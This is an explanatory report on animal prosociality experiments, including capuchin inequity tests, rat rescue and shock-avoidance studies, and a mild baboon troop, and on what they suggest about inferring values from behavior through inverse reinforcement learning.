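# What Animal Prosociality Research Suggests About Which Values Can Be Learned From Behavior Alone

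## What would it mean to learn a value from behavior alone?

Animal prosociality research is the study of how and why animals benefit one another. Behavior counts as prosocial if it benefits another individual, whatever the motive, but the field also covers punishment and protest at unequal treatment. Biologists and psychologists do most of the experiments. Philosophers debate what the results mean, because animals have no language and so might show which parts of morality can exist without it. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) proposed that research on animal behavior and the brain could also help people build AI systems whose goals are compatible with human values, since many of those values have roots that humans share with other mammals.

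In a well-known experiment, capuchin monkeys handed a small stone back to an experimenter in exchange for a piece of cucumber, which they would normally eat. When they saw a neighboring monkey get a grape for the same exchange, some stopped handing back the stone, refused the cucumber, or threw it out of the test chamber. Brosnan and de Waal (2003), in *Monkeys reject unequal pay*, interpreted the refusals as aversion to inequity.

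When a monkey rejects cucumber after seeing its neighbor get a grape, an onlooker can be sure only that it refused food it usually accepts. The reason has to be inferred. The monkey may object to getting less than its neighbor. Seeing the grape may have led it to expect one, in which case it would have been disappointed even without a neighbor. Or it may be upset with the experimenter, who had something better to give and didn't give it. The monkey cares about something different in each explanation, but all three predict the same refusal in this situation.

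### Values, behavior and norms

In this report, behavior means anything an agent does that a camera could record. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a monkey, a child or a computer program. A value is what an agent cares about, and it guides the agent's choices in both familiar and new situations. New situations matter most because agents with different values can behave identically as long as their circumstances stay the same.

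Suppose two animals, A and B, each choose between two levers while a companion sits in the next cage. The left lever delivers two pieces of food to the animal and two to the companion. The right lever delivers one piece to the animal and nothing to the companion. A cares only about its own food. B also cares about its companion's food, and values each piece half as much as a piece of its own. A compares 2 with 1 and presses left. B compares 2 + (½ × 2) = 3 with 1 and also presses left. Someone could watch for a month and see no difference between their choices. To tell A and B apart, the experimenter would have to change what the levers deliver.

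| | Left lever (self / companion) | Right lever (self / companion) | A presses | B presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 2 / 2 | 1 / 0 | left | left |
| After the change | 1 / 4 | 2 / 0 | right | left |

A now does better on the right, where it gets 2 instead of 1. B still prefers the left, which it values at 1 + (½ × 4) = 3, compared with 2 for the right. Their values differed from the start, but nothing in the first month could have revealed the difference.

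Conversely, people can make conflicting choices even when their values are compatible. Sarma and Hay borrow an example from negotiation theory in which two friends disagree about dinner. One insists on Indian food because they like spice, and the other insists on Italian because they want noodles. A Thai restaurant suits them both.

Norms differ from values. A norm is a standard, stated or unstated, for how members of a group ought to behave. Shared behavior alone does not make a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) gives the example of people sheltering from a rainstorm, who all do the same thing to avoid getting wet. Queuing at a bus stop is a norm, since other passengers will object if someone jumps the queue. A commuter who queues only to avoid glares complies with the norm without valuing what it protects. Someone else may care a great deal about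 fairness in a situation for which the group has no norm.

An explicit norm is one that people have put into words, such as "drive on the right", so that they can teach, dispute and revise it by talking. Most people also follow norms that few could state, such as how long to hold a superior's gaze. Animals cannot have explicit norms, more or less by definition. *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company* (Heyes, 2023), a psychologist's reply to her critics, treats language as necessary for explicit norms but allows that animals could have unstated ones, provided that group members comply with a pattern because others reward compliance or punish deviation.

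Unstated norms are hard to identify by observation. Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, point out that any behavior is consistent with infinitely many rules. If a monkey never takes food from infants, its rule might be to leave infants alone, or to leave them alone only when their mothers are within reach. It might also have no rule and simply dislike what infants eat. Philosophers therefore distinguish following a rule, where the rule guides the behavior, from merely acting in line with it.

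### How a value gets into an agent

An agent can inherit a value, learn it from experience or be told it. An inherited value is a disposition that natural selection favored in the agent's ancestors and that develops without any particular lesson. Learning from experience covers trial and error, watching others, and being rewarded or punished by them. Being told a value means that someone states in words what is good, required or forbidden.

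Most real cases mix these. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (Heyes, 2023) describes how adults "leak" their attitudes to children through emotional reactions and casual remarks about other people, without meaning to teach. Such a remark uses words, but the child has to work out the standard behind it, much as she would from a frown. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* (Monsó and Moore, 2023) summarizes Heyes's broader proposal that people learn to reason explicitly about norms through verbal commentary, which builds on a wordless habit of rewarding conduct they like and protesting conduct they dislike.

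What an agent inherits also matters. Heyes and the researchers she criticizes agree that children learn the content of their group's norms from other people. Those researchers think children inherit mental mechanisms specialized for learning norms. Heyes thinks children inherit general-purpose learning mechanisms, of a kind many animals have, and develop the specialized ones through social interaction. Both sides could observe the same good behavior in a six-year-old and disagree about what her genes contributed to it.

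If a tendency appears in a species without language, language is not necessary for having it. This doesn't show that anyone could learn the tendency from behavior, because the animals may not have learned it at all. Mormon crickets, for example, march in swarms and eat those that stop. Andrews and colleagues attribute this to basic mechanisms for catching prey and escaping predators, which are part of the crickets' shared biology, though from outside it looks like a strictly enforced rule. A machine watching the swarm would be getting its information from observation, which the crickets did not need.

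In a contrasting case, experimenters taught different groups of vervet monkeys to prefer either blue or pink corn. Infants adopted the preference of their birth group, and monkeys that later moved to a group with the opposite preference switched, even though both colors were available. Inheritance alone cannot explain why the preference changed when monkeys changed groups, so experience must have played a part. However, the vervets acquired a food preference, which is quite different from a value like fairness or kindness.

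To tell whether a tendency is inherited or learned, Heyes proposes asking whether the environment in which a creature develops supplies enough usable information to explain it. Researchers can ask this about differences between ages, between individuals or groups within a society, between societies, and between species. Inheritance is the better explanation if the tendency appears before the young have had any chance to pick it up, while experience is the better explanation if it varies with what each group's young get to see.

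A trait can be widespread, important, or early to appear without being innate, though people sometimes treat these features as signs that it is. Heyes notes that reading is widespread and important in many societies but is too recent an invention for natural selection to have produced dedicated machinery for it. Societies that face similar problems of cooperation may also arrive at roughly similar norms independently. So finding a tendency in animals without language, or in every human society, doesn't establish whether it is innate or learned.

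### Acquiring a value and inferring one

Whether a creature can acquire a value without words is a separate question from whether an observer can correctly infer that value from what the creature does. Animal B might have come to care about its companion through years of living together, but an observer could not have learned this from a month of its lever presses. Conversely, a waiter who serves the same customer every week can work out that she avoids meat, even if she got the conviction from a book.

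The questions arise together when one agent learns values by watching another. The watcher has to infer what the other cares about and then come to care about it too. The first step can happen without the second. For example, a field biologist can establish that capuchins prize grapes without coming to prize them herself.

Reward and punishment work differently because the learner doesn't need to infer anyone's values. A young monkey that gets bitten whenever it grabs an adult's food can learn to stop without knowing what the adult wants. But it may have learned only that grabbing gets it bitten, in which case it will grab when the adult is asleep. Its behavior would have changed without it acquiring the value an onlooker might credit it with. To learn a value from behavior alone, an agent that lacked the value would have to acquire it from the conduct it sees and the reactions to its own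 conduct, without any explanation, and then act on it in new circumstances.

### Working backward from actions to goals

Computer scientists have turned the observer's question into a formal problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer gives a program a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome. The program then learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This works well for chess, where a win can be worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. But Rawat and Rust (2026) observe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is far from clear what reward function would get a robot to scramble an egg.

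Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with a record of behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, were the first to state the problem formally. They had two uses in mind: passing on a skill by demonstration, and finding out what reward a "natural system", which could be an animal, is pursuing.

In the lever example, let *w* be how much an animal cares about a piece of its companion's food, compared with a piece of its own. In the first month, pressing left is the better choice whenever 2 + 2*w* is more than 1, which means *w* is greater than −½. A month of left presses therefore rules out strong spite, but still fits mild spite, indifference (*w* = 0) and generosity. After the change, left is better only when 1 + 4*w* is more than 2, so *w* must be greater than ¼. One left press under the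 new arrangement narrows the range of *w* more than the whole month before it. How far behavior can narrow the possibilities in general is a hard mathematical question, and Ng and Russell already knew that many reward functions can fit the same behavior.

Practical systems do this on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to estimate how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The model had 360 million parameters, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

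IRL differs from plain copying. A program that only copied animal B would record "press left" and couldn't adapt when the levers changed sides, whereas a program that had found *w* could work out which lever to press. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred reward function must match what the demonstrator wanted if the aim is to understand its motives, but not if the aim is to imitate it, as long as the function helps produce the right behavior.

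### Examples, rules or both

AI systems have no ancestors to inherit values from, so their designers have to supply them. Designers can write rules or a reward function, provide examples, or do both.

Sarma and Hay favor inferring human values from examples because they consider those values too rich and contradictory to write down correctly. They imagine a household robot that correctly infers that the family pet is nutritious, but doesn't account for what the pet means to the family, and cooks it. A small error in a machine's stated goals can do more damage as the machine becomes more capable.

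Examples can also leave a value unclear. The robot could study the family's dinners for years and find that they never ate the dog, but they never ate the goldfish or the neighbor's horse either, and their dinners don't show why. A one-sentence instruction would settle the question of the dog, but not what to do on a farm, where, as Sarma and Hay concede, some creatures are both companions and food. People also often act against what they care about. Skalse and Abate call the relationship between human preferences and behavior "incredibly complex," while most IRL methods rely on a simple assumption, roughly that people pursue their goals well apart from random slips.

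Sarma and Hay argue that a machine inferring human values must start with rough assumptions about them, and that better assumptions would let it learn from fewer examples. They informally divide human values into a mammalian part, a part due to human cognition, and a part due to thousands of years of social and cultural history. If they are right about the mammalian part, a child begins her first lesson in sharing with inherited dispositions that a machine lacks, so the same lesson may affect them differently.

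Experiments in *Language matters* (2024) found that the wording of a norm, such as "should" rather than "it is okay," can strongly influence whether people comply, particularly when the norm is weak. A plausible reason is that other people's behavior gives less guidance when a norm is weak, so the wording can add more.

### Why animals are a useful test

It is nearly impossible to tell apart what humans learn from others' behavior and what they learn from words. Heyes cites three-year-olds who protest "No, it does not go like this!" when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and parents who bring up fairness while looking at picture books with their children. By the time a child can take part in an experiment on sharing, she has already heard a lot about sharing. Many animals also have allies, rivals, infants to look after and food to divide, but they never hear rules explained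 by members of their own species.

Researchers can't ask animals for their reasons either, so they are in much the same position as an IRL program. In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys went without food when taking it would give another monkey an electric shock. They may have acted out of compassion, or they may have found the other monkey's reaction more unpleasant than hunger, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises. The missed meals alone can't show which explanation is right. Brain recordings sometimes provide a partial check. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied IRL to the movements of mice and compared the inferred reward with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in learning from reward. Mostly, though, experimenters have to change the situation, as in the lever example, in a way that should matter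 to an animal with one value but not to an animal with another, and see how the animal responds.

A tendency that animals have cannot depend on language, but one they lack does not necessarily depend on it. People also differ from monkeys in memory, foresight, self-control and other ways, any of which could explain the absence.

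## Do animals help others at a cost, and do they learn to?

A chimpanzee that has just caught a monkey may let another male take some of the meat. He may feel for the other's hunger, want to avoid a fight over the carcass, or be returning the favor after the other male shared meat the day before. Silk and House (2011), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Human Prosocial Sentiments*, use this example to explain why researchers turned to experiments. In a laboratory, they can control how much the helper gives up, and they can remove the animal that needs help and see whether the helper still acts the same way.

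### Freeing a companion

In the usual rescue test, one rat is trapped in a clear plastic tube in the middle of a small arena while another roams free. The tube's door opens only from the outside. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues gave each free rat one session a day for 12 days. Six of 8 rats learned to free a cagemate, and 10 of 12 learned to free strangers of their own strain, even though they met a different stranger every day.

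*Rats demonstrate helping behavior toward a soaked conspecific* (Sato, Tan and colleagues, 2015) used water instead of a tube. One rat stood in a shallow pool, which rats dislike, and its cagemate could let it onto dry ground by rolling a round door aside. Nine of 10 helpers opened the door, and they got faster over the sessions. In eight other pairs, tested with no pool and both rats dry, only one helper opened the door, and it did so irregularly.

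Sato and colleagues then tested whether rats would choose to release a cagemate before getting food. Five rats learned to open a door to release a soaked cagemate, and five learned to open one to get chocolate cereal. Each then faced two doors, one leading to the cagemate and one to the cereal. The rats trained on release opened the cagemate's door first in 78 percent of trials. Those trained on food did so in 48 percent, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. These results are too weak to support the researchers' conclusion that rats value helping more than food. The rats were also not hungry, and they could open both doors, so a rat that went to its cagemate first typically got its cereal about a minute later.

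Rescue also doesn't appear in every laboratory. Bernal-Gamboa, Hernández and colleagues (2021), in *Helping Behavior in Rats May Be Facilitated by Social Learning*, repeated the pool test with eight pairs of rats of another strain, and the helpers didn't learn to open the door. In a second experiment, half the helpers first spent five days getting used to the box, and on three of those days a researcher opened the door in front of them. These rats went from less than one rescue per session to 8.5, while the others stayed at about one. So a rat may have to learn what a door does before it can help, but the experiment doesn't show where the wish to free the other rat comes from.

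### Giving up food to spare another a shock

In *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, Church (1959) reported that rats pressing a bar slowed down when another rat showed pain, but soon got used to it. The slowdown was dramatic, and still detectable after ten days, in rats that had themselves received six short shocks, each following 30 seconds of shock to another rat. Rats that got shocks unconnected with another's pain slowed down less. Church treated the slowdown as a measure of anxiety, and the simplest reading is that the rats had learned to take another rat's pain as a warning that their own was coming. National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail* exaggerates this famous experiment, saying that a rat gave up food when it found that the lever that fed it also shocked its neighbor.

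In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats*, Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues (2020) let rats choose between two levers that each delivered one sugar pellet. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, pressing that lever also gave a rat next door a one-second shock. Nine of the 24 rats then pressed that lever 25 to 80 percent less. The rest showed no clear change, although they switched levers as readily as the nine when the other lever gave more food.

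The researchers varied the number of pellets to estimate how much food rats would give up to avoid shocking a neighbor. Rats would give up one pellet out of two, but not two out of three. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) describes a later version with a harsher choice, in which one lever delivered food to the rat and a shock to its neighbor, and the other delivered neither. Females tended to deliver more shocks than males in that version, whereas the sexes did not differ in the 2020 experiment.

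The rhesus monkeys that went hungry in the 1964 experiment by Masserman and his colleagues seem to have given up more. According to SHiPS's *The Evolution of Morality*, a set of teaching materials, seeing the other monkey was enough to produce the effect. The monkeys did not favor high-ranking monkeys. They favored cagemates slightly, though the difference could have been chance.

Monkeys that had received shocks themselves were more likely to go hungry, and rats showed the same pattern. Rats that had been shocked earlier were more reluctant in the lever test. In the pool test, rats that had been in the water learned more quickly to open the door when the roles switched, although they had also spent 12 sessions watching how it opened. Having suffered something may help an animal recognize the same trouble in another, or it may just teach the animal to fear the signs of it.

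### Giving food to a neighbor

In the most common primate test of generosity, the animal gives up nothing by helping. A chimpanzee chooses between two options that each give it one piece of food, but one also gives a piece to the chimpanzee next door. Because chimpanzees tend to pick the option with more food regardless of who gets it, the experimenter repeats the test with the next cage empty. The result counts as evidence of concern only if the chimpanzee prefers the generous option more strongly when another chimpanzee is there.

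Silk and House reviewed versions of this test from several populations, and the chimpanzees behaved as if they were indifferent. In other tests, however, chimpanzees unlocked a door so that another chimpanzee could reach a room with food, and handed over a tool that a neighbor needed. They also fetched a stick for an unfamiliar human who was reaching for it, and in one experiment they climbed two and a half meters to get it.

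Researchers have proposed several explanations for the difference, but Silk and House found none that fit all the results. One is that the chimpanzees didn't understand the food apparatus, but several teams checked that they did. Another is that chimpanzees see food as something to compete for, but then they should have preferred to leave the neighbor with nothing, and they didn't. A third is that they help only when asked. In one study they did release food more often to partners who tried to get it, but begging made no consistent difference in the food-choice tests, and in a rope-pulling task they kept working for a partner who rarely asked.

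They also noticed that chimpanzees did the helpful thing about half the time across all the experiments, and if anything slightly more often in the food-choice tests that they "failed". The results differed because passing depends on whether a chimpanzee does the helpful thing more often when it benefits someone than when it doesn't. For example, a chimpanzee would pass if it unlocked a door in half the trials when this helped someone and in a fifth when it didn't, but would fail if it picked the generous option 60 percent of the time whether or not anyone was next door.

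Results from smaller monkeys are mixed too. In one experiment, capuchins gave better food to a partner more often than to an empty cage, but the difference was small, and only three or four of the seven monkeys showed it, depending on which food they got themselves. In another, capuchins increasingly chose a token that got food for both monkeys, but the researchers never tested them with an empty cage. Marmosets that got no food themselves delivered it more often when a neighbor was there to receive it, although young females did not. Tamarins, which like marmosets raise their young cooperatively and often feed them, mostly chose without regard to their mates, so those habits alone may not explain why marmosets gave food.

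Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, argue that the disagreement persists partly because researchers use "helping" for behaviors that differ a good deal between species and sometimes within one. They reserve "prosocial" for voluntary acts that aim to benefit another, which excludes some behavior that has been called prosocial.

### Is the helper ending its own discomfort?

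The 1964 monkeys may have been sparing themselves something unpleasant, and the same doubt applies to rats. A rat that hates the sound of another rat squealing would help as long as helping was the quickest way to stop the noise. This distress-relief explanation predicts most of the same behavior as concern does. The two explanations predict different behavior when the helper has an easier way to stop the unpleasantness, such as walking away.

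Daniel Batson ran that test on people, in experiments that Silk and House describe. Volunteers watched someone receive what looked like electric shocks and could offer to take the shocks instead. Some knew they would have to keep watching if they refused, and others knew they could stop. People who felt strong empathy generally helped about as often either way. If they had been helping only to relieve their own distress, those who could stop watching would be expected to help less often.

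The rat experiments offer no evidence quite as clean. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats that came to open the door had spent more time near the closed tube than the others had, which would be odd if they were trying to avoid an unpleasant sight. But the arena was only half a meter across, so they could hear the trapped rat from anywhere in it. The rats also seldom freed strangers of an unfamiliar strain, even though recordings picked up about as many alarm calls as with a familiar strain, so the number of calls can't explain which rats got help. Rats may still find the calls of a familiar strain more upsetting.

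Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues ran a control in which eight rats had neighbors that received the same shocks as in the main experiment, but at times unrelated to which lever the rat pressed. None of the eight switched levers, so a neighbor's distress alone does not put rats off a lever. The control shows that rats respond to the consequences of their own actions, but not whether they object to the neighbor's pain or to the noise. A rat that only wanted quiet would not have switched either, since switching would not have stopped the noise.

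Two drug experiments suggest that the helper's own feelings are involved. The same researchers used a drug to switch off the anterior cingulate cortex, a region with cells that respond both when a rat is in pain and when it sees another rat in distress. The rats stopped avoiding the harmful lever but could still adapt their choices in other ways. Ben-Ami Bartal, Shan and colleagues (2016) found in *Anxiolytic Treatment Impairs Helping Behavior in Rats* that rats on an anti-anxiety drug were worse at freeing trapped companions. Both results should occur if rats help to relieve their own distress, but also if they help out of sympathy and sympathy in rats works by making them upset at another's trouble.

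Two findings count against the idea that rats open doors because they want company. In Sato's experiment, rats hardly ever let in a dry cagemate. *O Sister, Where Art Thou?*, a review of rescue behavior in ants, mentions another experiment in which rats released a soaked partner even when it came out into a different compartment, where they couldn't meet it. The same review mentions rats that had learned to free cagemates and then kept opening empty tubes just as often, which looks like habit. But in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate* (Blystad, Andersen and Johansen, 2019), rats opened the tube more often and sooner when it held a cagemate. Habit may account for some of the door-opening, but apparently not all of it.

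Together, the controls make curiosity an unlikely explanation and the desire for company an incomplete one. They do much less to rule out the possibility that rats help to relieve their own distress. *Response suppression to a distressed conspecific* reports two experiments designed to separate concern from simpler causes. The results supported two of those causes, general jumpiness after alarming events and learned associations, and gave no clear evidence of concern. *In search of prosociality in rodents* (Charron, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 80 studies and found rodents helping, sharing and cooperating, but many of the studies left out basics such as how the animals lived or exactly what the researchers did. The claim that rats help is well supported, while the claim that they do it for the other rat's sake is a reasonable guess.

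### Whom rats learn to help

Whatever the motive is, researchers can test whether upbringing affects it. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues used two strains of rat, one white and one black-and-white. The free rat was always white, and they varied which rats it had lived with.

| The white rat's past company | Trapped rat | Learned to free it |
|---|---|---|
| White rats | White cagemate | 6 of 8 |
| White rats | White strangers | 10 of 12 |
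| White rats | Black-and-white strangers | 4 of 16 |
| A black-and-white cagemate | That cagemate | 5 of 7 |
| A black-and-white cagemate for two weeks, then a white one | Black-and-white strangers | 8 of 12 |
| A black-and-white foster family from birth | Black-and-white strangers | 5 of 8 |
| A black-and-white foster family from birth | White strangers | 1 of 8 |

After two weeks of living with a single black-and-white rat, most white rats helped others that looked like it. The last two rows are the most relevant to inheritance. If white rats inherited a preference for their own kind, the fostered ones should have helped white strangers, but only one did. That rat was also the only one that had shared a nest with another white pup after its eyes had opened. Rats apparently learn which rats count as their own kind from those they live with rather than from their own bodies.

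The groups were so small that if one more fostered rat had freed a white stranger, the difference between the last two rows would no longer have been statistically significant. The fostered rats were also more anxious than the others and slower to start opening doors, and the experiment had no comparison group of rats fostered within their own strain. The other rows make the finding more believable because their results are consistent with it and involved no fostering.

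After living with black-and-white rats, the white rats also helped strangers of that strain. They did not need to watch another rat help first. The Charron review adds that adolescent rats tend to help members of other groups as well as their own, while adults tend to help only their own. If that holds up, rats acquire limits on whom they help as they grow up.

### Growing up in gentler company

Monkeys can learn a social style from their companions. Frans de Waal and Denise Johanowicz housed young rhesus monkeys with stumptail macaques, a related species that makes peace more quickly after a fight. The rhesus monkeys became more conciliatory, as Sapolsky and Share (2004) recount in *A Pacific Culture among Wild Baboons*. As with the vervets' taste in corn, inheritance alone can't explain the change.

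Sapolsky and Share studied a baboon troop in Kenya. In the early 1980s, its more aggressive males went every morning to fight a neighboring troop for food at a tourist lodge's garbage pit. Infected meat from the pit gave them tuberculosis, and all of them died, 46 percent of the troop's adult males. No other troop members died. The surviving males were unusually mild. Male baboons leave the troop they were born in at puberty, and the troop was still mild in 1993, when males from other troops had replaced all the survivors.

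The males in this troop were only relatively mild. Between 1993 and 1996 they had about as many aggressive encounters as males in ordinary troops, but they fought mostly with close rivals and bothered females and low-ranking males less. They also spent more time grooming with females. Low-ranking males in this troop did not have the raised stress hormone levels found in low-ranking males elsewhere.

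Sapolsky and Share compared five males that joined this troop with 12 that joined ordinary ones to find out how newcomers came to fit in. The five pushed females away from food and resting places as often as newcomers did elsewhere, so the troop was probably not attracting gentler males. The troop's members didn't seem to train them either. Females didn't become friendlier just after a newcomer had behaved well or colder after he had been aggressive, and resident males treated newcomers as they did in other troops. But the females were friendly to newcomers from the start and groomed them much sooner than females in other troops did. The surplus of females doesn't explain the troop's mildness by itself, because other troops with at least two females per male looked like ordinary troops.

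The remaining possibilities are that the newcomers copied the resident males, or that they calmed down because the females were friendly and nobody was picking on them. If they copied the residents, they learned a way of behaving by watching, but if they were responding to better treatment, they may have been capable of it all along. Sapolsky and Share also mention that when experimenters moved female baboons into a group of another baboon species, the females adopted its social structure within hours, which seems fast for a change in what an animal cares about. A better test would be to follow a male who left the mild troop and see whether he stayed gentle in a more aggressive one. Sapolsky and Share ask what happens to such males but had no observations to answer the question, and their evidence, from one troop and five newcomers, can't settle much else.

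In all these cases experience changed how often animals were kind, or to whom, but the motive could already have been there. The fostered rats had lived with other rats since birth, rhesus monkeys make peace without stumptails to teach them, and male baboons groom females in ordinary troops too. To show that experience can create concern for others, researchers would have to start with animals that have none. Church came closest to producing a new response to another's pain, but that response was probably fear.

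## Do animals object when a partner is paid more?

The capuchins that turned down cucumber sat side by side in pairs, separated by a mesh partition, and took turns trading stones for food. Brosnan and de Waal began with ten monkeys, but only the females reacted to unequal rewards in preliminary tests, so the published results come from five females. Each had 50 chances to trade in each of four conditions. *Yerkes study* (Duncan, 2003), a university news report, gives the share of trades they completed. To complete a trade, a monkey had to hand back the stone and accept the cucumber.

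| Condition | What happened in the other compartment | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | The partner traded a stone for cucumber | 95% |
| Inequality | The partner traded a stone for a grape | 60% |
| Effort control | The partner got a grape without trading | 20% |
| Food control | The experimenter put a grape there, with no monkey present | 55% |

The drop from 95 to 60 percent made the experiment famous, but the monkeys refused slightly more often when the grape went into an empty compartment and there was no partner whose pay they could object to. Grapes were in view in every condition except equality, so seeing them may have been enough to make cucumber unappealing.

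Brosnan and de Waal replied that, as a session went on, the monkeys refused more often when a partner was eating grapes but less often when grapes were piling up uneaten in an empty compartment. With only five animals, the 2003 test of this difference could not have reached the usual standard of statistical significance. In a 2004 reply to critics, Brosnan and de Waal compared the trends from trial to trial instead and found a clear difference. This supports their argument, though the data still came from five monkeys, and a partner that keeps picking up grapes and eating them may hold a monkey's attention better than a pile of grapes does.

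The effort control is the best evidence that the partner mattered. The partner got a grape in both the inequality test and the effort control, but the monkeys refused twice as often in the effort control, where the partner had done nothing to earn it. They may have resented working for less than their partner got for free. They may also have noticed that a monkey that didn't trade was getting grapes, and stopped trading themselves.

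### A formula for disliking inequality

Brosnan and de Waal took the term "inequity aversion" from economics. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, used it to explain why people share fairly in some experiments and act selfishly in others. They assumed that some people care about their own payoff and also about how it compares with the other person's:

U = own payoff − α × shortfall − β × surplus

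U is utility, or how much the person likes the outcome. The shortfall is how much less she gets than the other person, and the surplus is how much more. At least one of them is always zero. The number α measures how much she dislikes being behind, and β measures how much she dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is between 0 and 1 and never larger than α, so being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead. Someone with β = ½ who has more than the other person would be indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to them.

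Suppose a piece of cucumber is worth 1 to a capuchin and a grape is worth 3, and α measures how much the monkey dislikes being behind its partner. If it accepts the cucumber, it is 2 behind, and its utility is 1 − 2α. If it refuses, it gets nothing and the partner keeps the grape, so it is 3 behind and its utility is −3α. Accepting is better by 1 + α, an advantage that grows with the monkey's dislike of being behind, so under this formula it should never refuse.

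Refusing can remove the inequality in the ultimatum game, which economists often use to study fairness. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A capuchin that could cancel its partner's grape by refusing would get a utility of 0, which is higher than the 1 − 2α it would get by accepting if α is greater than 0.5. People often refuse low offers in this game, although a purely selfish player would accept anything above zero.

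In their 2004 reply, Brosnan and de Waal agreed that their monkeys could not change how the rewards were divided. They had wanted to know whether capuchins would notice unequal treatment and react to it, and they considered giving something up to change another's outcome a separate ability.

People also refuse in cases the formula can't explain. In the impunity game, a responder who refuses loses her share but the proposer keeps his, much as the partner keeps the grape. *Evolution of responses to (un)fairness* (Brosnan and de Waal, 2014) reports that people refuse about half as often in this game as in the ultimatum game. So a refusal that widens the gap could still be a protest against it. Brosnan and de Waal suggest that protest helps the loser outside the laboratory because the partner may share more next time, or the loser may leave and find a better partner. This could explain why natural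 selection would favor such protests, but it doesn't show whether the capuchins were protesting.

### Disappointed with the food or with the experimenter

According to the disappointment hypothesis, animals refuse a poor reward because they expected a better one, perhaps after seeing or eating it earlier, whatever a partner receives. *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals* (Oberliessen and Kalenscher, 2019) describes an experiment in which capuchins refused cucumber no more often when their neighbors got grapes. But the neighbors, which were used to grapes, refused cucumber more often. These monkeys did not have to work for their food, which may have affected the result. Past experience also can't fully explain the 2003 results, since the monkeys that refused cucumber had not been getting grapes in the same test.

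Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017), in *Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*, proposed that the animals are disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given them something better. They tested this with nine chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. A chimpanzee pulled a tool out of an apparatus that held one piece of preferred food and one of less-preferred food. One piece landed on a table and the other in a trap, out of reach. The chimpanzee could then push the tool back in to get the piece on the table. The chimpanzee being tested always got the less-preferred piece, after the preferred one had landed on the table on its partner's side.

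The researchers varied whether a person placed the food or a machine tipped it into place, and whether the partner's room had a chimpanzee in it or was empty. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of refusals.

| Why the chimpanzee refuses | Person or machine | Partner or empty room |
|---|---|---|
| Its partner gets more | No difference | More refusals with a partner |
| It expected the better food | No difference | No difference |
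| The person could have treated it better | More refusals with a person | No difference |

The chimpanzees refused more often when a person gave out the food, and a partner's presence did not make them refuse more. These results match the last row. In a Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology press release, Engelmann said that chimpanzees seem to compare how a social partner treats them with how that partner could treat them. If so, they have expectations about how others should treat them, which are arguably closer to morality than a preference for grapes is.

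The comparison between person and machine is less reliable than the one between partner and empty room. Each chimpanzee was tested both with a partner and with an empty room, but received food from either a person or a machine, not both. With only nine chimpanzees, one of these two groups had at most four members, so a few fussy individuals could have produced the difference. Watching a person choose the worse piece by hand may also draw more attention to the food than watching a platform tip.

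Oberliessen and Kalenscher add that a chimpanzee needs considerable understanding to realize that an experimenter could have done better. They also argue that an animal that feels badly treated by a person is still showing a form of inequity aversion. This second objection depends partly on how the term is defined. If inequity aversion means objecting because a partner receives more, a chimpanzee that refuses just as often when the next room is empty isn't showing it, even if it feels unfairly treated.

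Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues ran a similar test on monkeys in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* (2023). In the Leibniz Association's *The evolution of the sense of fairness*, Stefanie Keupp, who led the study, attributes the monkeys' behavior to disappointment with the human and some competition over food. Dogs seem to differ. McGetrick and Range point out in *Inequity aversion in dogs* (2018) that dogs worked longer without a reward when alone than when a partner was getting rewards. If the dogs had only been disappointed in the experimenter, the partner should have made no difference. Still, a partner's rewards may also remind a dog of what it is missing.

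### Putting the experiments together

Most of these experiments involved only a handful of animals. For *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (2024), Ritov, Völter and colleagues requested the original data from 30 publications and received it for 23. The combined data included 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. Engelmann, a member of the team, had already argued for the disappointment explanation.

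Of the 23 studies, six originally reported inequity aversion, 12 did not find it, and five found it only in some animals or under some conditions. In one chimpanzee study only the males showed it, and in another only the females did. These results could reflect real differences between groups of chimpanzees, but chance also tends to produce such results when researchers divide small samples into smaller ones.

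Ritov and colleagues first compared trials in which a partner got better food, or the same food for less work, with all other trials. The estimated odds of refusal were 29 percent higher when the partner was better off (a log-odds difference of 0.257), but this result was not significant at the usual 5 percent cutoff. The p-value was 0.09, meaning that if inequality had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 9 percent of the time. They also found no significant effect in chimpanzees or capuchins alone, or when they analyzed unequal food and unequal effort separately.

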